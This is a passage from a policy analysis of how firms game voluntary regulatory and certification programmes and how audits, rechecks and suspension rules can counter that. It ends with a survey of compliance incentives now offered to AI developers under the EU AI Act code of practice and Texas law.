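An increase in pollution from membership is harder to explain than no effect. King and Lenox suggest that a programme can act as a "smoke screen". When good and bad firms all belong, neighbours and campaigners can't tell which ones to press, and after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. Poor performers then face less pressure and make less effort. But the estimated increase may also come from a flawed instrument, since Dow could respond to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. The earlier draft, with a smaller sample, found no average change in pollution per worker, and increases of 7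 to 9 percent only in some versions. The evidence that membership failed to reduce emissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised them.

Symbolic adoption of this kind shows up when members' results after joining improve no faster than those of similar non-members.

### What outside certification added

The trade association was changing the programme by 2002, when the industry answered its critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system". The association also made members hire independent auditors. According to a conference draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the audits started in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate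 every three years.

The audits had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

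One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but did not check its emissions. A company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Much of what members promised had also become compulsory. By 2002 the law covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

### Attracting the worst firms

If a programme accepts firms' safety claims without checking them, even a dangerous firm can join by paying the fee and completing some paperwork. It may also want the reward more than a safer rival does, because it has more suspicion to overcome.

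TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year, relied mainly on the sites' own assessments of their practices. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested about half a million popular websites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

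| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4 percent |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5 percent |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0 percent |

A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site a little less after seeing the seal.

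Part of the gap may exist because TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, since sign-up forms and downloads give a site more ways to fail such tests. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Edelman looked only at sites with those features. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict junk mail or bundled software, so a site could follow every rule and still fail. The study shows that the seal misled visitors, but not that its holders broke their promises.

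The problem also seems to have grown as membership grew. Edelman classed none of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 sites in January 2006. He had no test results from 1998, so he judged the early members by their later behavior. But the pattern makes sense, because respected companies joined first and gave the seal a reputation that later applicants could exploit. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it was paid by the sites it certified.

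BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely. Three of its 287 members failed, compared with about seven expected at the average rate for other sites, though the difference could be due to chance. The seal's strictness also kept it small. It had issued 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

It is good for a programme meant to improve firms to attract bad ones, such as the heavy emitters that joined 33/50, provided they do improve. Their membership is a problem if the programme is meant to show the public which firms are safe.

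### False reports and staged performances

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. The ratings affect which homes families choose, and for years they depended partly on staffing figures that the homes reported themselves. These figures covered only the two weeks before an inspection, and the government rarely audited them.

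In April 2018 Medicare began measuring nursing home staffing with daily payroll records, which a 2010 law had required it to collect. Kaiser Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared staffing under the old and new methods at more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12 percent. Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt studied 15,399 homes and also found that 70 percent had reported more staff than their payrolls showed. The gap was largest at for-profit homes, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*.

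Temporary staffing increases, as well as false reporting, help explain the gap. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) describes payroll records that show staffing rising around the time of an inspection and falling once the inspectors leave. An auditor who compared a home's report with its time sheets for those two weeks could detect false reporting but not a temporary increase, because the extra nurses really were at work. Medicare needed records for the rest of the year to see that the increase was temporary.

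Medicare still relies on the homes' own reports for many of its other measures. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated ratings among 1,219 California homes. They used a statistical model of homes that showed no sign of inflation to predict the highest rating each of the others could plausibly earn, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health research foundation. They treated homes rated above that maximum as likely inflators. This is weaker evidence than the payroll comparison, because an unusually good home could also exceed its predicted maximum. Homes do have a strong incentive to inflate their ratings. Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service* explains that a home with three stars from its inspection could reach five by scoring well on the measures it reported itself.

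False figures don't match records kept for other purposes, as auditors found when they checked injury rates at VPP sites. Payroll records are a good check on staffing figures because a nursing home that adds nurses who don't exist to its payroll has to explain where their wages went. Staged performances can be detected by their timing because the figures peak when an inspector is due.

### Moving effort to what the regulator measures

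A firm can also game a scheme while reporting accurate figures. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a chemical plant has 100 hours a week for safety work. It can use them to deal with everyday hazards such as wet floors, which affect its injury rate, or to check valves whose failure could cause an explosion. Nobody outside the plant can measure the valve checks. In the table, harm is in arbitrary units, and the harm prevented by each kind of work is assumed to rise with the square root of the hours, so each extra hour prevents less harm than the one before.

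| Hours on everyday hazards | Hours on valves | Everyday harm prevented | Explosion harm prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,265 | 632 | 1,897 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,414 | 0 | 1,414 |

A plant that cares equally about both kinds of harm will split its hours evenly. If a regulator offers a reward that doubles the gain from preventing everyday injuries, the plant's best choice becomes the second row. Its measured results improve by 26 percent, and the regulator will probably call the reward a success, but the total harm prevented falls by 5 percent. A plant that cared only about the reward would choose the bottom row, where workers are least safe despite the best measured results.

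Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. A regulator can similarly keep the reward for low injury rates small, but this works only if the plant has its own reasons to check the valves. The regulator could also find a way to measure the valve checks, or the plant could give the two jobs to separate teams so that a bonus for one doesn't take hours from the other. The conflict also weakens if the plant responds to the reward by hiring more safety staff instead of dividing the same 100 hours differently.

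Researchers have seen this shift of effort in practice. Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that workers sacrificed quality when a bonus rewarded quantity (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). Lu (2012) studied an earlier set of nursing home report cards, which Medicare introduced in 2002 (*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*). Homes' scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other inputs, which suggests that they had redirected existing effort.

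A firm can also do the least that earns the reward, as firms did when they used the EPA's Audit Policy mostly to disclose paperwork violations. In 2018 Medicare announced that a nursing home with seven or more days in a quarter without any registered nurse would drop to one star for staffing. Afterwards, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that 27 percent fewer homes reported such days, but 7 percent more reported days with a nurse present for less than the required eight hours. Some homes may have brought in a nurse just long enough to avoid the penalty. Residents were still better off than with no nurse at all, and the inspector general saw an overall improvement.

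### Honest error, learning and useful practice

Defenders of voluntary programmes can reply that much of this isn't gaming, and the nursing home case partly supports them. Medicare warned against comparing the old and new staffing figures because the two systems counted hours differently. If the payroll system deducts a half-hour meal break from every eight-hour shift and the old reports did not, recorded hours fall by 6 percent, about half the average decrease. The payroll figures may also leave out hours that salaried staff work beyond 40 a week, although four out of five nursing home employees are paid by the hour.

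These differences can't easily explain why the gap was largest at for-profit homes, and they can't explain the rise around inspections, because that rise appears within the payroll records themselves. *Under pressure* (2019), another study of nursing homes, found no direct evidence of false reports but called them "a strong possibility". The same judgment seems about right for the staffing figures.

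To tell honest mistakes from gaming, a regulator needs to know whether the errors favour the firms and which firms make them. Careless mistakes should lower a firm's score about as often as they raise it, and a confusing definition should affect all firms in much the same way. Gaming should produce errors that favour the firm, especially where a small change earns a large reward, such as just above the cutoff for another star. The regulator can also explain the rule again and correct the mistakes it finds, after which honest firms should stop making them.

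The evidence from Responsible Care doesn't fit well with the idea that some members need time to learn. If they did, firms that have belonged for longer should perform better, and each firm should improve in the years after it joins. King and Lenox found no significant change among firms that joined late, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data showed no benefit for emissions, though they ran for twelve years after the programme began.

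The most persuasive evidence for Responsible Care concerns accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, covered 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15 percent from the same starting point.

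The smaller estimate is easier to believe because, using instrumental variables, the study also found a larger reduction in the kinds of accidents the programme's codes covered (5.75 per 100 plants) than in all accidents together. But even a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants would be a real benefit, which the researchers value at about $180 million a year.

Members may therefore have prevented accidents while doing nothing about emissions, or even letting them rise. The two-task model could explain this, since an explosion costs the company money and damages the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal did, while routine emissions attract less attention. Responsible Care looks like a failure if it is judged only by pollution, even though it looks successful at preventing accidents.

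The programme may also have helped firms outside it. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and King and Lenox found that non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members did not. Members were supposed to check their suppliers' and customers' environmental practices and provide training where necessary, which could have spread good practice. Campaigners could also have shifted their attention to non-members. But 33/50 and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act came at the same time, and either could have had the same effect. To credit Responsible Care, researchers would need to show that non-members improved most where they did business with members.

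TRUSTe made a similar defence in its reply to an early version of Edelman's study (2006). It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Those changes may have been useful or may only have reworded a privacy policy. Running SiteAdvisor's tests on each site before and after it received the seal, and on applicants that TRUSTe turned away, could have shown which.

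### Traces and countermeasures

| Form of gaming | Trace in the data | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Joining without effort | After joining, members improve no faster than similar non-members | Tie the reward to results, and remove members that don't deliver them |
| Attracting the worst firms | Members are worse than non-members when they join and stay worse, or new members are worse than earlier ones | Check each applicant's record before admitting it |
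| False reports | Figures differ from independent records, and most of the errors favour the firm | Use records made for another purpose, such as payroll, and audit a random sample |
| Staged performances | Results peak around inspections | Collect data all year and make some visits unannounced |
| Moving effort to measured tasks | Measured results improve while unmeasured ones get worse | Measure more of what matters, or make the reward smaller |
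| Doing the cheapest thing that qualifies | Results cluster just past the cutoff, or most reports concern trivial problems | Increase the reward gradually with performance, and give more credit for serious problems |

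## Checking claims and removing firms that fail

Most of the countermeasures to gaming depend on checking what firms claim. The regulator has to decide who picks the checkers, who pays them, how often and what they check, and what a firm loses by failing. In most audit markets, the firm picks and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may attract more. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

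### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the state's pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the limits. Highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm couldn't work for one plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

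The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a random 233 of them to a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not where it would happen. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left average pay unchanged.

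Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect to be checked. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19 percent of the colleges', were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low that it looks suspicious.

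The next table uses the study's estimates for all the pollutants combined. The last column assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | Share of violations that auditors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant picks and pays the auditor | 44.3 percent | 15.5 percent | 35 percent |
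| New system | 38.5 percent | 33.1 percent | 86 percent |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors moving to the new system. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 percent of the auditors' readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

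About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a reduction of 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings nearly halves the effect, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

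The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the board rarely penalized plants that were slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

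A second experiment with the same board tested whether more government inspections would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), an accompanying report for the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Raising inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, and the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the new audits worked better than extra inspections.

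### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but the changes probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor who wanted repeat business would gain from being lenient, even if a central fund paid the fee. Random assignment removes that motive, but an assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the measurements, and rechecks make both riskier. A fee below the cost of the work would encourage auditors to skip measurements no matter how they were chosen.

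Some separate evidence supports two of the parts, the accuracy payments and the surprise rechecks. Reported pollution under the new system was falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. Auditors who had recently been rechecked by surprise at an old-system plant reported more accurately at such plants afterwards, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

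They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the rechecks colluded with the auditors.

The board approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits which plant. India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs repeat audits by regulators and pooled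 fees, so that firms don't pay their auditors directly. Gujarat's results support that argument, since they come from all the measures combined.

### How often to check

The audit rate a regulator needs depends on what a firm gains by lying and what it loses if exposed. Suppose a false claim is worth *G* to a firm, and exposure costs it *L* as well as the gain. If the regulator audits the claim with probability *a*, and an audit always finds the falsehood, the firm keeps *G* with probability 1 − *a* and loses *L* with probability *a*. Cheating doesn't pay when

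(1 − *a*)*G* ≤ *aL*, which means *a* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is $5 million and *L* is $20 million, the audit rate has to be at least 20 percent. At that rate, a firm that cheats has an 80 percent chance of keeping $5 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $20 million, so its expected gain is zero.

Real audits miss some false claims. If an audit catches a false claim only half the time, the regulator has to audit twice as many claims, or 40 percent. The regulator may also fail to act on a finding, which affects the firm's calculation in the same way as a missed falsehood. The next table keeps *G* and *L* the same and uses two detection rates from Gujarat for illustration.

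| Chance that an audit finds the falsehood | Chance that the regulator acts on it | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| 86 percent (Gujarat's new system) | 100 percent | 23 percent |
| 35 percent (Gujarat's old system) | 100 percent | 57 percent |
| 35 percent (Gujarat's old system) | 50 percent | Over 100 percent, so audits can't deter cheating |

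Fewer but better audits can therefore cost less in total. For every 100 firms, 57 audits at the old price of 24,000 rupees would cost about 1.37 million rupees, and 23 at the new price of 45,000 would cost about 1.04 million. Rechecking a fifth of the 23 would use up some of the saving, but probably not all.

A regulator can also do fewer audits if it raises the penalty. With *L* at $95 million, an audit rate of 5 percent would be enough in the simplest case. But a firm can't lose more than it owns, and officials may hesitate to impose a penalty that would ruin it. A very large penalty also does more harm when the auditor has made a mistake.

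The formula assumes that firms can't predict the audits. One audit every five years is an average audit rate of 20 percent a year, but a firm that knows the schedule can cheat safely for four years unless the auditor also examines the years since the last visit. In Gujarat, plants under both systems also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. The colleges' rechecks didn't have that weakness.

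### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

The Gujarat audits were compulsory, so they can't show whether checking improves a voluntary programme. Canada's Certificate of Recognition is a better test. Alberta introduced it in the mid-1990s for firms with a system for managing workplace safety. An external auditor examines the firm every three years, and the firm audits itself in the other two years. The firm normally needs a score of at least 80 percent.

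The main reward is money. A certified firm in Alberta can get back up to 20 percent of its workers' compensation premiums if it keeps its claim costs below a target. *Evaluating OHS prevention programs* (McLeod, 2014) reports that British Columbia offered a 10 percent rebate for a safety certificate and another 10 percent for a certificate in managing injuries and helping people return to work. Many large construction and oil companies also require their contractors to be certified. By 2016, certified firms employed 47 percent of Alberta's workforce, and Alberta expected to pay more than C$72 million in refunds that year.

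*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 similar uncertified firms. Before certification, the two groups had almost the same rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job beyond the day of the injury. The firms that later joined had an 8 percent higher rate of disabling injuries, a category that also includes those that put workers on lighter duties. So members weren't already safer than the comparison firms when they joined, unlike VPP's members, who probably were.

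After certification, lost-time injuries fell 14 percent more than in the comparison group, but disabling injuries, which also include those that led only to lighter duties, fell only 3 percent more. Some firms were probably moving injured workers to lighter duties instead of preventing injuries. Suppose a group of firms would otherwise have had 100 lost-time injuries and 100 that led only to lighter duties. By these estimates, they would instead have 86 lost-time injuries and 108 that led only to lighter duties, or 194 in total. Eight of the 14 lost-time injuries that seem to have disappeared would have moved to the lighter-duty category.

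That may still be an improvement, if the injuries were less severe or the workers recovered better at work. But a rebate based on claim costs rewards a firm for bringing workers back early, whether or not they are ready, and for discouraging them from claiming. The results for 2011 to 2015 are more encouraging, with a 21 percent larger fall in lost-time injuries and a 13 percent larger fall in disabling injuries. Giving injured workers lighter duties can't explain the fall in disabling injuries, which is the wider category, but workers claiming less often could.

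McLeod and colleagues were cautious about crediting the certificate, because something else, such as a new safety manager, could have led a firm both to apply for it and to have fewer injuries.

### Who audits and what they look at

The effect of certification depended on the audit. Alberta has a simpler version of the certification for firms with up to ten employees, and it had little or no effect on injuries. Almost half of these firms' audits gave a perfect score, and the scores were unrelated to injury rates. Results also varied with the safety association that certified the firm. Manufacturers certified by their own industry's association had a 31 percent larger fall in lost-time injuries, while firms certified by the energy industry's association showed no effect in any sector.

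*The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (McLeod, 2019) found that construction firms in British Columbia with better scores from external auditors had clearly lower injury rates. The link was much weaker when firms audited themselves. Firms that scored lowest in the audit on investigating and reporting accidents had about 50 percent more injuries, while low scores on safe work practices or company rules made almost no difference.

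An auditor could reasonably spend more time on accident investigations and less on rulebooks. But the audit has 14 parts, and some of the differences between them are probably due to chance. Firms would also shift their effort to whatever counted most, which could weaken the link with injuries.

*Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 similar uncertified ones from 2009 to 2020. Lost-time injuries fell 28 percent more at the certified firms, with a margin of error from 16 to 37 percent. Injuries without lost time fell no faster at the certified firms, and there was no effect at small firms or outside construction. Macpherson and McLeod warned that unmeasured selection might explain part of the result even in construction. IHSA, the association that runs the scheme, advertises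 certification as a "guaranteed way to make a safer workplace" in *28% safer workplaces with COR®*. It also describes the 28 percent as a gap between the two groups' injury rates, when it is a difference in how much those rates fell.

A newer scheme in Ontario pays firms as they progress and doesn't require them to complete the programme. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) found some evidence of fewer injuries, but only among certain groups of firms. The COVID-19 pandemic makes this result hard to interpret, because infections at work counted as injuries, and the effect on lost-time injuries was larger when they were excluded.

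### Mexico's Clean Industry programme

Mexico's Clean Industry programme let plants delay inspections and possible fines by getting a certificate that they were clean, as Vidovic and Khanna explain. This reward appealed most to plants that expected trouble with regulators. *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues, 2010) used data on more than 100,000 facilities and found that the programme drew in dirty plants under pressure from regulators. The programme therefore enrolled plants with room to improve, which many voluntary programmes fail to do. But the paper found no large, lasting improvement, since regulators didn't fine participants at a substantially lower rate than other plants.

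Fines are a rough measure of pollution because regulators can only fine violations they find. If they inspected certified plants less, participants should have had fewer fines even without becoming cleaner, which makes the result look worse for the programme. If they watched participants more closely because of their poor records, the extra scrutiny could have hidden real improvement.

*The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2013) argues that the programme could help even if joining didn't make plants cleaner, because it helped regulators decide where to inspect. Suppose 40 of 100 plants are dirty, and 50 plants get certified, 5 of them dirty. The other 50 then include 35 dirty plants, so an inspector who visits only uncertified plants will find a dirty one 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when picking from all 100 at random. The paper found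 that compliance and certification across industries fitted a model of this kind.

This benefit depends on certified plants being cleaner than the rest, and Blackman and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they stayed cleaner. If 20 of the 50 certified plants in the example were dirty, the inspector would learn nothing from the certificate. Both studies could be right if certificates were more informative in some industries than in others, or more informative soon after the audit than a few years later.

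### OHSAS 18001 and ISO 14001

OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety, required certain procedures but set no limit on injuries, so a certificate didn't necessarily mean that a workplace was safe. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines whether certified workplaces were safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, describes the data, which combined records from some of the largest certification companies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

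The study found a selection effect, meaning that safer organisations were more likely to get certified. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, presents the study as evidence that safety management systems also make workplaces safer. The selection effect alone makes the certificate useful to a buyer choosing a supplier. But a regulator that wants its reward to reduce injuries should count only the improvement after certification.

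In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Michael Toffel studied thousands of US manufacturing facilities and found that those adopting ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, already had better environmental records and improved further afterwards. He contrasted these results with those of earlier programmes that had no independent checks, and suggested that the checks might explain the difference.

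Responsible Care's later audits had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, and Clean Industry's certificates brought no large, lasting improvement, so outside checks can't be the whole explanation. The Canadian evidence suggests that the quality of the audit matters more than whether there is one. An audit is more likely to help if its scores predict harm and perfect scores are hard to get.

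### Why agencies keep members that fail

An audit deters cheating only if firms that fail it lose something, and agencies are often slow to take the reward away. OSHA let most of the VPP sites where workers had died stay in the programme. Expelling a firm embarrasses an agency that has called it a leader, especially if reporters ask why the agency admitted it. It also makes membership targets harder for officials to meet. The firm may challenge the decision, so officials have to gather evidence to defend it, while leaving the firm in the programme takes no work. Officials may also keep a firm for better reasons, such as a belief that they can do more for its workers by staying on good terms with its managers.

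Firms can anticipate this reluctance. In the earlier example, if audits find half of the false claims and the agency acts on only half of its findings, it needs an audit rate of 80 percent to deter false claims, compared with 40 percent if it always acted. An agency that can't afford more audits could get the same deterrence by acting on more of its findings.

Automatic suspension reduces the reluctance to remove firms by making the loss of rewards the default. Suppose a member loses its rewards on the day a worker dies in an accident at its site, and regains them only after an investigation clears it. No official has to declare that the agency was wrong about the firm, and the suspension implies no finding of guilt. The firm also has a reason to cooperate so that the investigation ends quickly, whereas under the usual arrangement it gains from delay.

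Certificates that expire work in a similar way. Alberta's lasts three years, and a firm must pass another external audit to renew it. VPP sites, by contrast, could remain members when OSHA was late in reviewing them. Punishing a firm for the agency's delay would be unfair, so the agency could allow a short extension or let the firm use an auditor from an approved pool.

### What should trigger suspension or removal

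Removal alone is a weak penalty for the most dangerous firms. Firm C, from the first section's example, would have to spend $10 million a year to qualify honestly for a reward worth $2 million. If it lies to qualify and is caught, losing the reward and its membership leaves it no worse off than if it had never joined, so no audit rate below 100 percent would deter it. With an audit rate of 10 percent, and audits that always find the lie, the regulator would need to add an $18 million penalty to deter C from lying.

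Expulsion works better against firm B, which would make $0.5 million a year as an honest member but saves $1.5 million by skipping the improvements. If the regulator catches B, takes back that year's reward and bars it for the next three years, B loses four years of honest profit, or $2 million. An audit rate of 43 percent would then be enough to deter B from cheating, even without a fine.

The response should also depend on what happened. A false claim shows that the regulator can't rely on the firm's word. An accident may show that the firm is dangerous or may be bad luck, so the regulator needs time to find out. One year of poor results says little about a small site. A workable set of rules might be:

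| Event | Immediate response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a false claim or a concealed incident | Suspend all rewards | If confirmed, remove the firm, recover past rewards and add a fine |
| Death or other severe harm | Suspend all rewards | Restore them if an investigation finds no serious violation, otherwise remove the firm |
| Refusing access or missing an audit through the firm's own fault | Suspend all rewards | Remove the firm if it doesn't allow the audit within a fixed period, such as 30 days |
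| Results below the required level | Order an extra audit and a plan to improve | Remove the firm if results are still poor at a fixed deadline |
| A less serious problem that the firm promptly reports and fixes | No suspension | Check the repair, and suspend the firm if the problem returns |

The last row is there because automatic suspension gives firms a reason to hide problems, especially near misses. Firms also need to expect a much heavier penalty for concealing an incident than for reporting it.

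Officials could still avoid a suspension by not recording the event that triggers it. They might classify a death as unrelated to work or reduce a serious violation to a minor one. Whoever decides whether a trigger has occurred should therefore not run the programme or have membership targets. The regulator could also publish a list of suspensions, with dates and reasons, so that outsiders can compare it with news reports and court records.

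Suspending a firm before the facts are clear will sometimes hurt an innocent one. India's 2025 audit rules require due process before the authorities suspend or bar an auditor, which makes sense when the penalty takes away somebody's livelihood. But a firm suspended from a voluntary programme loses only a bonus and goes back to the inspections and penalties that apply to everyone else. If the reward is worth $2 million a year, a mistaken three-month suspension costs the firm $0.5 million, and the regulator could repay it if the reward was money. The regulator can't easily repair a damaged reputation, so it should state plainly in the public notice that the suspension is automatic and the investigation isn't finished.

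The investigation also needs a deadline, or suspension could become another way to postpone a decision. For example, the rules could end a suspended firm's membership after six months unless a senior official outside the programme gives written reasons for restoring it.

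## Rewards now offered to AI developers

Governments have begun to offer AI developers the kinds of reward that chemical plants and airlines get. The largest, protection from lawsuits, exists mainly in bills. The rewards already in law mostly reduce penalties, and several US schemes offer no clear reward for voluntary work. Developers must also meet minimum legal requirements, such as California's rules on disclosing safety practices and certain incidents.

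### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets compulsory rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will follow those rules. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents for their most capable models. The EU is therefore mainly rewarding firms for choosing a particular way to comply with the law, rather than for doing more than it requires.

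Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to the code, while other developers have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions. The second reward is that Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

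The Act does not specify the size of the discount. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If signing the code reduced that fine by a tenth, and the developer had a 2 percent chance of such a fine each year, the discount would be worth €1.2 million a year on average. That is very little for a company of this size, so predictable treatment by the regulator is probably the bigger attraction.

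Article 101 also refers to commitments a developer has made, without mentioning whether it has kept them. The Commission could refuse a discount to a signatory that ignored the code, but if it granted one, it would be rewarding symbolic adoption.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

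The EU's AI Office checks whether signatories keep their promises, but it depends on them to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026. The company did not report the first, which involved RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes the lack of reporting partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers, so it may not have been a violation. It recommends a broader reading of the law and stronger incentives for voluntary reports.

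### Defences in Texas and Colorado

A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans a few uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves. The state's attorney general enforces it. A company has a defence if it discovered its own violation in certain ways, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

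The defence rewards companies for looking for problems but doesn't require them to tell the state about them. A company could find a violation, keep quiet, and raise the defence only if the attorney general sued. The EPA's Audit Policy, by contrast, rewards only firms that report what they find. Most of the law's bans also apply only to companies that intended the harm, so a company that released a dangerous model by mistake would seldom need the defence.

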